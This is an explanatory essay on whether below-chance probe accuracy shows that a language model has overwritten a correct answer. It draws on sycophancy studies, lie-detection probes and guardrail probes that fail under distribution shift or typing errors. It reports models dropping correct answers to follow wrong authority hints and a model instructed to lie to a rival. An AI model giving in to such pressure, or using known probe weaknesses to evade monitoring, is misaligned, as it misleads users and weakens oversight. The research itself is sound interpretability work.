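# Below-chance probe accuracy as evidence that one answer has replaced another inside a language model

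## What a probe measures, and the ways an internal answer can change

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the correct answer to a question, from the numbers inside a neural network. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally. Researchers are usually interested in probes that score well. In the odder case of below-chance accuracy, a probe that works under ordinary conditions scores worse than random guessing on altered inputs.

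Some researchers take a below-chance score as evidence that the network has overwritten one answer with another. They reason that random damage should lower a probe's accuracy to chance, but not below it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, drew this conclusion from medical exam questions that came with a physician's wrong hint. Jayabahu (2026), however, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case in which one probe scores far below chance while a second probe recovers the correct answer perfectly from the same activations. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what a probe is attached to, what its score measures, and what can happen to an answer inside a network.

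### Layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. The intermediate numbers a model computes for a particular input are its activations, as distinct from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input.

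Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name "residual stream" to the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. Attn is the output of the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP is the output of a small network (a multi-layer perceptron) that works on each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

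Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, so they don't overwrite information the way saving a file does. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, which it can do by writing the negative. They had seen only hints of this, but *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) then documented it in a four-layer transformer, where certain heads consistently remove the output of earlier heads. Replacing C with B therefore involves two operations, subtracting a signal for C and adding a signal for B, and a network could easily perform one without the other.

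The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can carry many pieces of information at once, each along its own direction. The dot product u·h measures how much of the direction u the vector h contains.

Each token position has its own stream, and the model computes the next token from the stream at the final position. In a multiple-choice prompt that ends with "Answer:", the model therefore has to produce the letter there. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) located the choice by running the same question twice with the options reordered, so that the correct letter changed, and copying the final-position vector at one layer from one run into the other. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the decisive layer was 24, where the copied vector made the model switch to the letter from the run it came from.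 Later layers mostly carried the choice forward and raised the probability of the selected letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had earlier described a consistent mechanism in Chinchilla, a much larger model, in which some heads bring the content of the correct option to the final position and other heads there pick the matching letter. A probe on the final position in a late layer is therefore measuring something very close to the model's choice of output.

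### Training a probe and scoring it

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe to study what individual layers contribute. A researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records the vector h at one layer and one position, and trains a classifier to predict the answer from h without changing the model.

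For a four-option question, a linear probe computes four scores, Wh + b, where W is a table of weights with one row per letter and b holds one constant per letter. The probe predicts the letter with the highest score. Training usually uses logistic regression, in which a formula turns the scores into probabilities and an optimiser adjusts W and b until the correct letters get high probability, often with a penalty on large weights. With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data by accident, so it should be judged only on held-out questions. Jayabahu, for instance, trains on 70 percent of the recorded trials and tests on the rest.

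The four scores compete. Whether C beats B depends on the difference between them,

(w_C − w_B)·h + (b_C − b_B)

and this difference can turn negative because the score for C fell, because the score for B rose, or both. The prediction alone does not distinguish these cases.

An MLP probe has a nonlinear step in the middle, W₂g(W₁h), where g typically sets negative numbers to zero. This lets it learn combinations that no linear probe can, such as a property that holds exactly when two features agree. It can also memorise more easily. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the word vectors of an older language model, ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task in which every word had a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task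 and 71.2 percent on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Because the second probe did nearly as well with random tags, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Below, "probe" means a linear probe unless stated otherwise.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the probe's top letter is correct. The chance baseline is the accuracy of predictions that carry no information about the answer, given how often each answer occurs in the test set. With four equally frequent letters, it is 25 percent. If C is correct for 40 of 100 questions, a rule that always predicts C is 40 percent accurate without using any information about individual questions.

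For yes-or-no properties, many studies instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same statements with a cut-off of 0.5 is only 50 percent, because the probe misclassifies the 0.4 and the 0.6. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off and depends only on the ranking. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every positive example ranks below every negative one. Flipping the sign of the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe at 0.02 separates the two classes as well as one at 0.98, but in the reverse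 order. An AUROC below 0.5 is called inversion.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can change a model's inputs by adding a wrong hint, inserting a negation, or instructing the model to lie. A frozen probe is trained on activations from the original inputs and applied unchanged to the altered ones. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on activations from the altered inputs.

One reason to freeze a probe is that anyone using it as a lie detector has to train it on cases where the truth is known and then rely on it in other cases. Freezing also makes a change in the probe's score easier to interpret, because the change must come from the activations or from a different mix of questions. With a new probe, the change could also come from the probe itself.

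Jayabahu shows how much this can matter. Differently worded system prompts instructed Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One probe, trained on ally conversations under a reference wording, ranked the rival conversations with an AUROC of at least 0.875 under all 14 other wordings. When a new probe was trained on the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the reference probe scored 0.986 and the new probe 0.080 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations. The new probes were refitted to each wording, but they were never trained on rival conversations. Someone who had only the refitted probes' scores might well have concluded that some wordings reverse the model's internal answer.

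A frozen probe has the opposite weakness. It uses only the directions that were useful in training, so it can fail because the answer has moved to other directions. Refitting the probe on the shifted inputs, with the original correct answers as labels, tests whether the answer can still be read out linearly.

### What can happen to answer C

Suppose a model is asked which planet is closest to the Sun, and the options are A (Venus), B (Mars), C (Mercury) and D (Earth). On the plain question, a probe trained on clean activations gives C a score of 4 and the other letters 0. Someone then appends a remark that favours B. The table lists what might happen inside the model, using illustrative scores chosen to make the cases easy to distinguish.

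| Change | What happens to the signals | Frozen scores for A, B, C, D | Frozen probe picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stays readable | Nothing relevant changes | 0, 0, 4, 0 | C |
| Degradation | Noise unrelated to the correct answer swamps the signal for C | 1, −1, 0, 2, and different on the next question | Any letter |
| Re-encoding | The signal for C moves to a direction that the probe does not read | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No preference |
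| Suppression | Later layers push C down and put no particular rival in its place | 0, 0, −3, 0 | A, B or D |
| Added rival signal | A signal for B outweighs the signal for C, which is still present | 0, 6, 4, 0 | B |
| Substitution | The signal for C goes and a signal for B stands in its place | 0, 4, 0, 0 | B |
| Erasure | No information about C remains in any form | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No preference |

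Re-encoding and erasure produce the same row of scores, so a frozen probe cannot distinguish them. An added rival signal and substitution both lead the probe to predict B, and would produce the same accuracy over a whole test set. The full scores can help distinguish these two, because C comes second when a rival signal is added but ties with A and D after substitution.

Suppression occurs even in ordinary factual recall. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds that when models list several correct answers to one query, attention to the answers already given lowers their scores in the deeper layers, which keeps the model from repeating itself. In the final layers, the last token position still promotes all the answers, with the next one ranked highest. The model therefore retains information about an earlier answer even after suppressing it.

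A probe's output can also distinguish precisely between replacing a value and removing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) edits the activations of BERT, an older language model, and checks the result with probes that played no part in the edit. If an edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, the checking probe should assign all its probability to "plural". If it is meant to remove grammatical number, the probe should spread its probability evenly over the possible values. For the planet question, a probe should assign high probability to B after substitution and equal probability to each possible answer after erasure.

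Erasure is a much stronger claim than the others in the table because it covers every direction and every kind of probe. Taken literally, it rarely fits a wrong-hint experiment, because if the hint is always wrong, activations that encode only "the hint was B" still carry the information that the answer is not B. The claim must also specify a location. C may be absent from the final token position at layer 28 but remain at the positions of the answer options, and a later attention head could copy it back from there.

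These changes can also occur together. A network might reduce C along the direction the probe reads, add B there, and keep a copy of C elsewhere. This would count as substitution when measured with the frozen probe and as re-encoding when measured with a refitted one.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe can show that information is readable from the activations without showing that the model uses it, a limitation the probing literature has warned about for years. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the procedure. Researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, so the probe's success describes the activations but doesn't show what the model's later layers use. Barez and colleagues add that a stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. They also warn against inferring from a low probe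 score that the property is absent.

Finding out what a model uses takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the probe's direction w from the activations,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues did this with linguistic properties, high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in the model's performance. An absence of change proves little, though, because the model may hold a second copy of the information.

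In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a true/false probe and instructing the model to answer falsely. They broke the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 200 features on the two lists had only 22 in common. Deleting features near the top of both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and deleting random sets flipped 1 percent. Yet the probe-only deletions changed the probe's readout most, by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. A probe's score can therefore shift a lot while the model's answers hardly change, so a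 frozen probe's switch from C to B is not yet evidence that the model has made the same switch.

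## The argument from below-chance accuracy, and the experiment that made it

Joswin and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave each model the questions once on their own and again with a remark attributing a wrong answer to a medical student or doctor, along the lines of "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". The remark cited a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief medical resident or a board-certified physician.

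The models followed the hint more often when its source had a higher rank, although the prompt included no instruction to consider rank. In Gemma, for example, the first-year student's hint flipped 68 answers, while the chief resident's flipped 291.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had found almost no such effect. They added wrong opinions ("I believe the right answer is B") to general exam questions for seven models. The models agreed with these opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average, but describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percent. Joswin and colleagues reply that those labels described skill rather than a recognised position, that they were often unrelated to the subject of the question, and that users were vouching for themselves. The two experiments differ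 in all three respects, so it is unclear which matters. In both, a wrong hint made models abandon answers they otherwise get right, and the argument about probes depends only on that finding.

### What the probes found

To find out what happened to the correct answer inside the models, Joswin and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes to predict the correct letter from the activations at each layer. They trained the probes only on questions without hints, then applied the frozen probes to the same models' activations on questions with hints. They scored two groups of questions separately. On "flipped" questions, the model was right without the hint but followed the hint when it got one. On "resisted" questions, it kept the correct answer despite the hint.

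Under the physician's hint, probe accuracy on the flipped questions fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05, far below the chance baseline of 0.25. Accuracy dropped sharply for both linear and MLP probes. On the resisted questions, the same probes stayed almost perfectly accurate for all four personas.

The questions on which the model resisted contained the same added sentence as those on which it gave in, so the probes can't have failed merely because the prompt was longer or mentioned a physician. Something must have differed between the two groups of questions.

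The size of the collapse also depended on who gave the hint. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint lowered probe accuracy moderately and the students' hints lowered it less, even though the model had switched to the hinted answer on every question in these groups. If the probe merely tracked the letter the model was about to output, its accuracy should have fallen equally in all of them. This is weak evidence, because the students' hints changed the model's answer on few questions and their curves are noisy.

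### The logit lens and the crossover layer

Joswin and colleagues also used a method that needs no trained probe. At the end of its last layer, a transformer multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early:

lens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

The logit lens converts a layer's activations into a score for each possible next token by applying the model's final LayerNorm, a rescaling operation, and then its unembedding matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) points out that this amounts to setting everything the later layers would add to zero. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the scores for A, B, C and D at each layer to see which letter scores highest.

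On the flipped questions, the hinted letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen. Joswin and colleagues report that the probes' accuracy collapsed at the same depth. They call these layers late, though layer 17 is just past the middle of Llama's 32 layers.

In other experiments, the change in Llama occurred at nearly the same depth. Wang and colleagues rescaled the four logits at each layer so that the highest was 1 and the lowest 0, and saw the user's wrong opinion become dominant around layer 19. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama 400 humanities questions along with statements from three other models, a "jury" that unanimously argued for a wrong answer. The wrong letter took the lead at layer 17. They then copied the activations at one layer from the run without the jury into the run with it. Copying at layers 10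 to 12 had no effect, copying at layer 14 began to bring back the correct answer, and copying at layer 18 or later restored 96.8 percent of the probability that answer had lost. The jury's effect is therefore complete by layer 18, but the experiment doesn't show what the effect consists of, because copying the activations restores everything at once.

The logit lens is less informative about the answer that loses. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied the lens at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that layer's vector into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model answered "Paris" instead of "Rome", so the vector contained information the model could use even though the lens didn't rank it first.

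The lens can also fail outright. Belrose and colleagues found that in two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. They attribute part of this to drift, meaning that a layer may represent a feature differently from the final layer, whose format the lens assumes. Because the methods agree in Llama, the crossover is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. Still, a low lens probability for the correct letter is poor evidence that the model no longer represents it.

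### Erasure and displacement

Joswin and colleagues conclude that the physician's hint erases the correct answer, and describe the hinted answer as displacing it. There is a reasonable case for some change of this kind. If the hint had only blurred the answer, probe accuracy should have fallen to chance, but it fell below chance. The hinted letter becomes the leading prediction at the same depth, and the pattern appears in three models from different developers but is absent when the model doesn't follow the hint. Step-by-step reasoning only partly restored the correct answers.

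Displacement, or substitution, leaves open whether C survives elsewhere in the activations, while erasure rules that out. Research on deliberately removing information from activations defines erasure precisely, at least for linear probes. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for editing activations so that no linear predictor can recover a chosen label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that a yes-or-no label is erased when no affine predictor (a weighted sum plus a constant) achieves a lower expected loss on the edited activations than the best constant prediction. A logistic probe fitted to such activations gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the data it was fitted to is exactly 0.5.

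By this standard, an accuracy of 0.05 is evidence against erasure. If the four letters are equally common, someone who rules out the probe's answer and guesses among the other three will be right about 0.95 / 3, or 32 percent, of the time, compared with 25 percent from blind guessing. The probe's answer therefore still carries some information about the right one. Joswin and colleagues could fairly respond that they mean erasure in a looser sense, in which the model no longer holds C as an answer and keeps only a trace of which letter the physician named. That is possible, but the low score doesn't establish it.

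Both words also suggest that the hint removed a correct answer that was already there, which is doubtful in Llama. Wang and colleagues found that with a wrong opinion in the prompt, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes on questions without a jury, reading at the position where the model starts its reply. These probes were 41 percent accurate at layer 14 and 80 percent at layer 19. The hinted letter therefore takes the lead in roughly the same layers where the correct letter normally becomes readable. The hint may have kept the correct answer from forming at that position, and a frozen probe would score below chance in that case too.

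One of Joswin and colleagues' measurements gives little evidence either way about what happened to C. For each persona, they averaged the shift that its hint caused in the activations and compared it with a "knowledge direction", the difference in average activations between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong when given no hint. In Gemma and Qwen the two were nearly at right angles (absolute cosine below 0.15 at the crossover layer). The researchers take this to mean that authority acts through its own subspace. That might count against overwriting, because a signal in separate directions could outweigh an answer without removing it. However, the knowledge direction tracks whether the model can answer a question, not which letter is correct, and averaging over questions with different correct and hinted letters would cancel much of what is specific to a letter.

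### Five premises

Kumarappan and Mujoo stated the argument from below-chance accuracy as an explicit rule two months before Joswin and colleagues. By their rule, the hint has degraded the answer signal if a frozen probe's accuracy falls toward chance (25 percent), and has substituted another answer if accuracy falls below chance. They reason that in the second case, the direction the probe learned for the correct answer now points to a wrong one.

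They applied the rule to all 400 questions, whether or not the model had given in. The probe at the final layer was right on 75 questions (18.75 percent) when the jury's statements were in the user's message, and on 6 (1.5 percent) when they were formatted as the model's own earlier replies. But after intervening on the activations, they concluded that the jury mainly suppresses features associated with ordinary reasoning, so they use "substitution" for the flip in the probe's output and "suppression" for the mechanism behind it. If both descriptions can apply to the same experiment, the probe's accuracy alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

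To get from a low score to the conclusion that one answer has replaced and erased another, the argument needs five premises:

1. A disturbance that has nothing to do with which answer is correct cannot push a probe's accuracy below chance.
2. The score really is below chance.
3. The rival answer has taken the original answer's place.
4. The probe was reading the correct answer, and not something that merely coincided with it.
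5. The original answer is no longer there.

Joswin and colleagues assume that the claim about disturbances is true. The questions where the model resisted the hint are a partial check, since they show that a hint doesn't damage the probes on every question. They don't show what an unrelated disturbance would do on the questions where the model gave in.

They do measure the score itself, and they compare it with a fixed line at 0.25. That is the right chance baseline if the four letters are about equally common among the flipped questions. The gap between 0.25 and 0.05 is large, so a modest imbalance in the letters wouldn't close it.

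The experiment's evidence is mixed on whether the hinted letter has replaced the correct one. The logit lens, which doesn't rely on the probe, shows the hinted letter in the lead. The probe curves show only how often the probe predicted the correct letter. An accuracy of 0.05 could mean that the other 95 percent of predictions all went to the hinted letter, or that they were spread over the three wrong letters. Even if they all went to the hinted letter, its signal might have been added to the correct letter's without replacing it.

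Joswin and colleagues assume the probe was reading the correct answer. On any question a model gets right, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a probe trained on such questions could have learned to detect either one.

They also assume that the original answer is gone. The collapse of the MLP probes does not rule out that the answer survives in some nonlinear form, because those probes were frozen too. They had learned only patterns that were useful on questions without hints, so they could not have learned a form that the answer takes only when a hint is present. Finding such a form requires a refitted probe, and neither Joswin and colleagues nor Kumarappan and Mujoo report one.

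*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of measurement for a different task, picking one value from about 50 candidates. Using only trials on which the model had picked the wrong value, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct one from the final-layer activations. In one setting, the probe was 73.9 percent accurate, about 37 times the chance rate, so the correct answer was still readable in the last layer on most of those trials. Whether the same holds for the physician's hints is an open question, because the task is different and no physician had argued for the wrong value.

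## What noise, a common shift and a label-dependent change do to the score

The argument from below-chance accuracy assumes that a disturbance unrelated to the correct answer cannot push a probe below chance. For linear probes, this is a mathematical claim and is nearly true. Its conditions matter because a shift can ruin a probe's accuracy without removing any information, and because the claim does not hold for MLP probes. The results assume equal numbers of test examples for each label. With unequal numbers, they hold for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label) but not for plain accuracy.

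### Two possible answers

Suppose a probe gives every statement a score and labels it true if the score exceeds a cut-off t. Let S₁ be the score of a random true statement and S₀ the score of a random false one. Balanced accuracy is then

½ P(S₁ > t) + ½ P(S₀ ≤ t) = ½ + ½ [P(S₁ > t) − P(S₀ > t)]

It falls below one half only if false statements exceed the cut-off more often than true ones do.

Assume that on clean inputs true statements score higher in a strong sense: for any cut-off c, true statements are at least as likely as false ones to exceed it. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Now let a disturbance add a random amount N to each score, with the same distribution for true and false statements and no dependence on the clean score. A disturbed score exceeds t exactly when the clean score exceeds t − N. For any particular value n of N, dominance gives

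P(S₁ > t − n) ≥ P(S₀ > t − n)

Averaging over the possible values of N preserves the inequality, so P(S₁ + N > t) ≥ P(S₀ + N > t), and balanced accuracy stays at or above one half. N can be random noise, a constant or their sum, so the proof also covers a common shift, which moves every score by the same amount. It applies to disturbances of the activations too, because adding a vector e to them changes a linear probe's score by w·e.

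In the following example, the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 for true statements and −1.5 for false ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The cut-off is 0.

| Change | Mean, true | Mean, false | Standard deviation | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Added noise with standard deviation 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
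| Common shift of 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Means reversed | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Making the noise ten times stronger lowers accuracy to 0.52, but no amount of noise lowers it below 0.5. The common shift moves almost all the statements above the cut-off, so the probe labels nearly all the true statements correctly but also labels 93 percent of the false ones as true. Of the three changes, only reversing the means lowers accuracy far below chance.

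Stochastic dominance is a strict condition, which two normal distributions satisfy only if they have the same spread. If the false statements in the example had a standard deviation of 3, clean accuracy would be 0.81, and a common shift of −4 would lower it to 0.486. This is below chance because a larger share of the widely spread false scores than of the true ones would still be above the cut-off.

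Without dominance, the drop below chance is still limited. Suppose the clean probe misses a fraction m of true statements and accepts a fraction f of false ones. Moving the cut-off down can't reduce the share of true statements above it below 1 − m, so the difference in brackets can't be less than −m. Moving it up can't leave more than f of the false statements above it, so the difference can't be less than −f. Balanced accuracy after any disturbance of this kind is therefore at least

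½ − ½ max(m, f)

If a probe misclassifies 5 percent of the examples with each label, a common shift can't lower its accuracy below 47.5 percent. An unlucky common shift might therefore explain a score of 48 percent, but not one of 7 percent.

### What it takes to reverse a ranking

AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a common shift doesn't change it, and neither does multiplying all the scores by the same positive number.

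For normally distributed scores, *When Less is More* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives a formula that makes the condition for inversion explicit. In the present notation, it is

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The denominator is positive and Φ(0) is one half, so AUROC is below 0.5 exactly when μ₁ is less than μ₀. For a linear probe,

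μ₁ − μ₀ = w·(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations for true and false statements on the shifted inputs. Inversion therefore occurs when the arrow from the average false statement to the average true one points against the probe's direction w. If the two classes also have the same covariance (the same spread in every direction), this is also exactly when balanced accuracy falls below one half, wherever the cut-off is.

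Now suppose that altering the inputs moves the activations by d₁ on average for true statements and by d₀ for false ones. The gap between the mean scores becomes

(clean gap) + w·(d₁ − d₀)

A shift shared by both classes leaves the gap between them unchanged. In the example, the clean gap is 3, so inverting it would require the scores of true statements to fall by more than 3 relative to those of false statements. Clear inversion therefore requires a label-dependent change larger than the original gap. Such a change does not by itself show that the network has replaced its answer, because a wrong hint already depends on the label, since it must differ from the correct answer.

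### When the cut-off fails but the ranking survives

Under Kumarappan and Mujoo's rule, a fall in probe accuracy toward chance counts as degradation of the answer signal. But a common shift in the scores can produce the same fall without changing their order, and something close to this happens with real probes.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic responses, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. They trained it on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer alongside the question, then applied it without retraining to other forms of pressure on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over the two models.

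| Form of pressure | Accuracy at the original cut-off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training, new questions | 99.4% | 1.000 |
| User challenges the model's answer in a later message | 50.8% | 0.786 |
| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 51.8% | 0.752 |

Under a later challenge, the probe still ranks a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one 79 percent of the time, even though its accuracy alone makes it appear useless. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the cut-off failed but the ranking did not.

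The ranking also got worse, though, so a common shift can't explain the whole loss. If the scores were normal with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.786 would allow about 71 percent accuracy at the best cut-off. By this estimate, moving the cut-off would recover about 20 of the 49 lost percentage points, and the rest were lost because the two groups of responses overlap more than before.

Updating a model can make a probe's cut-off wrong while barely changing how well the probe ranks prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts, with the cut-off set to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. They kept the probe and cut-off fixed and replaced the underlying model with a newer or further-trained version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one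 other, while AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. A simple statistical model that shifts and stretches the scores of harmless prompts predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of 63 comparisons.

The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6 to 79.1 percent. Balanced accuracy increased from about 69 to 82 percent because the original cut-off was deliberately strict. A common shift can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the original cut-off.

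Writing style has a similar effect on medical probes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on textbook-style text to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the test items as patient questions, clinical notes or casual messages lowered AUROC by only about 0.1 on average. But in one model the best cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. When the same probes were tested on a different medical exam collection, AUROC fell much further, to between 0.52 and 0.60 in the four models, so the ranking was close to chance but not reversed.

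*REDE* (2026) also distinguishes ranking from cut-off in cancer diagnostics, where a change of measuring platform or patient group can move both tumour and non-tumour scores across a fixed threshold. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) finds that English-trained probes can still rank problems in other languages, but the same score corresponds to a different success rate in each language. When one label is much more common than the other, a misplaced cut-off can take plain accuracy far below 50 percent. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a frozen video-model probe had an AUROC of 0.748 but was right only 13.8 percent of the time on a test set with 13 percent positives.

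### Typing errors and a loss hidden by AUROC

AUROC can stay nearly unchanged even when more than the cut-off has failed. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious messages from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then introduced about three typing errors per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop in place of a question mark. AUROC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent.

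A common shift can't explain this loss. David and colleagues reset the cut-off to restore the 1 percent false-alarm rate, which would also have restored the original detection rate if all the scores had shifted equally. The typing errors must therefore have changed the order of some scores. AUROC hardly changes because it averages over all pairs of messages, most of which are still easy to rank, but the detection rate at a strict cut-off depends heavily on the few malicious messages that now score among the harmless ones.

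The median score barely moved for either class, but the 5 percent of malicious messages with the largest drops lost at least 0.49, and the 5 percent of harmless messages with the largest rises gained at least 0.185. The difference the researchers describe between the two classes isn't necessarily evidence of a label-dependent change inside the model. If the scores are probabilities, a malicious message that starts near 1 can move far only by going down, and a harmless one near 0 only by going up. Noise that ignores the label would then look label-dependent, so it is safer to compare the scores before the probe converts them to probabilities.

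The disturbance was also local. A single neighbouring-key error rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but this effect fell below 15 percent of its initial size within about ten tokens. The information the original probe used was still available a short distance later. When David and colleagues added a fixed 30-token suffix after the message and trained a probe to read at its end, typing errors reduced detection by only 0.6 percentage points.

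### Four possible answers

With more than two labels, adding the same vector v to all the activations changes a linear probe's scores by Wv. The score for A therefore changes by c_A on every question, the score for B by c_B, and so on.

Suppose the probe was perfect on the clean questions, and after the change it picks B on a question whose answer is A. Since A used to beat B on that question, the score for B must have gained more than the score for A, so c_B > c_A. If the probe also picks C on a question whose answer is B, then c_C > c_B. Anyone can follow these mistakes from letter to letter. If every letter had at least one mistake, the chain would never end, and with a limited number of letters it would eventually return to one it had already passed. That would require something like

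c_A < c_B < c_C < c_A

which is impossible. At least one letter must therefore have no mistakes, namely the letter whose score gained the most. With K equally common letters, its questions make up 1/K of the test set, so accuracy is at least 1/K. An overwhelming push toward B on every question reaches this minimum exactly, because the probe then always answers B and is right on a quarter of four-option questions.

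The same reasoning covers random noise in the activations. Under any particular disturbance, the probe still correctly answers every question whose answer is the letter whose score gains the most. Averaging over disturbances preserves the lower limit on accuracy, as long as they don't depend on the question. If the clean probe was imperfect, it still correctly answers at least the questions for that letter that it got right without noise, so accuracy is at least r/K, where r is the clean accuracy on the probe's worst letter.

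We can apply this to Joswin and colleagues' linear probe, which was about 5 percent accurate on the questions where the physician's hint changed the model's answer. If the four letters were equally common among these questions and the probe was 90 percent accurate on them without the hint, then in the worst case all its errors without the hint were on questions with the same correct letter, and it was 60 percent accurate on those. A common shift or label-independent noise could then not lower overall accuracy below 15 percent. Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 5 percent requires a change that depends on the correct answer.

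### Where the guarantee stops

MLP probes don't have this protection, because adding the same vector to all activations need not change their scores by the same amount. Imagine activations that consist of a single number h, with true statements at 0 and false ones at 2. An MLP probe with the score

|h − 2| − 1

gives true statements +1 and false statements −1, so it classifies both perfectly. After a common shift of 2, true statements are at 2 and false ones at 4. They now score −1 and +1, and accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero. Nothing in the training data prevented this, because the data contained no examples near 4. A linear score that goes down between 0 and 2 has to keep going down.

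MLP probes don't always behave this badly in practice. When Shire and Kim repeated part of their test with MLP probes, AUROC changed by at most 0.0079 in nine comparisons, and the false-alarm rates changed about as much as they had for linear probes. Still, a below-chance score from an MLP probe alone doesn't establish a label-dependent change. In Joswin and colleagues' experiment, the linear probe collapsed too, so the inference can rest on the linear probe's result.

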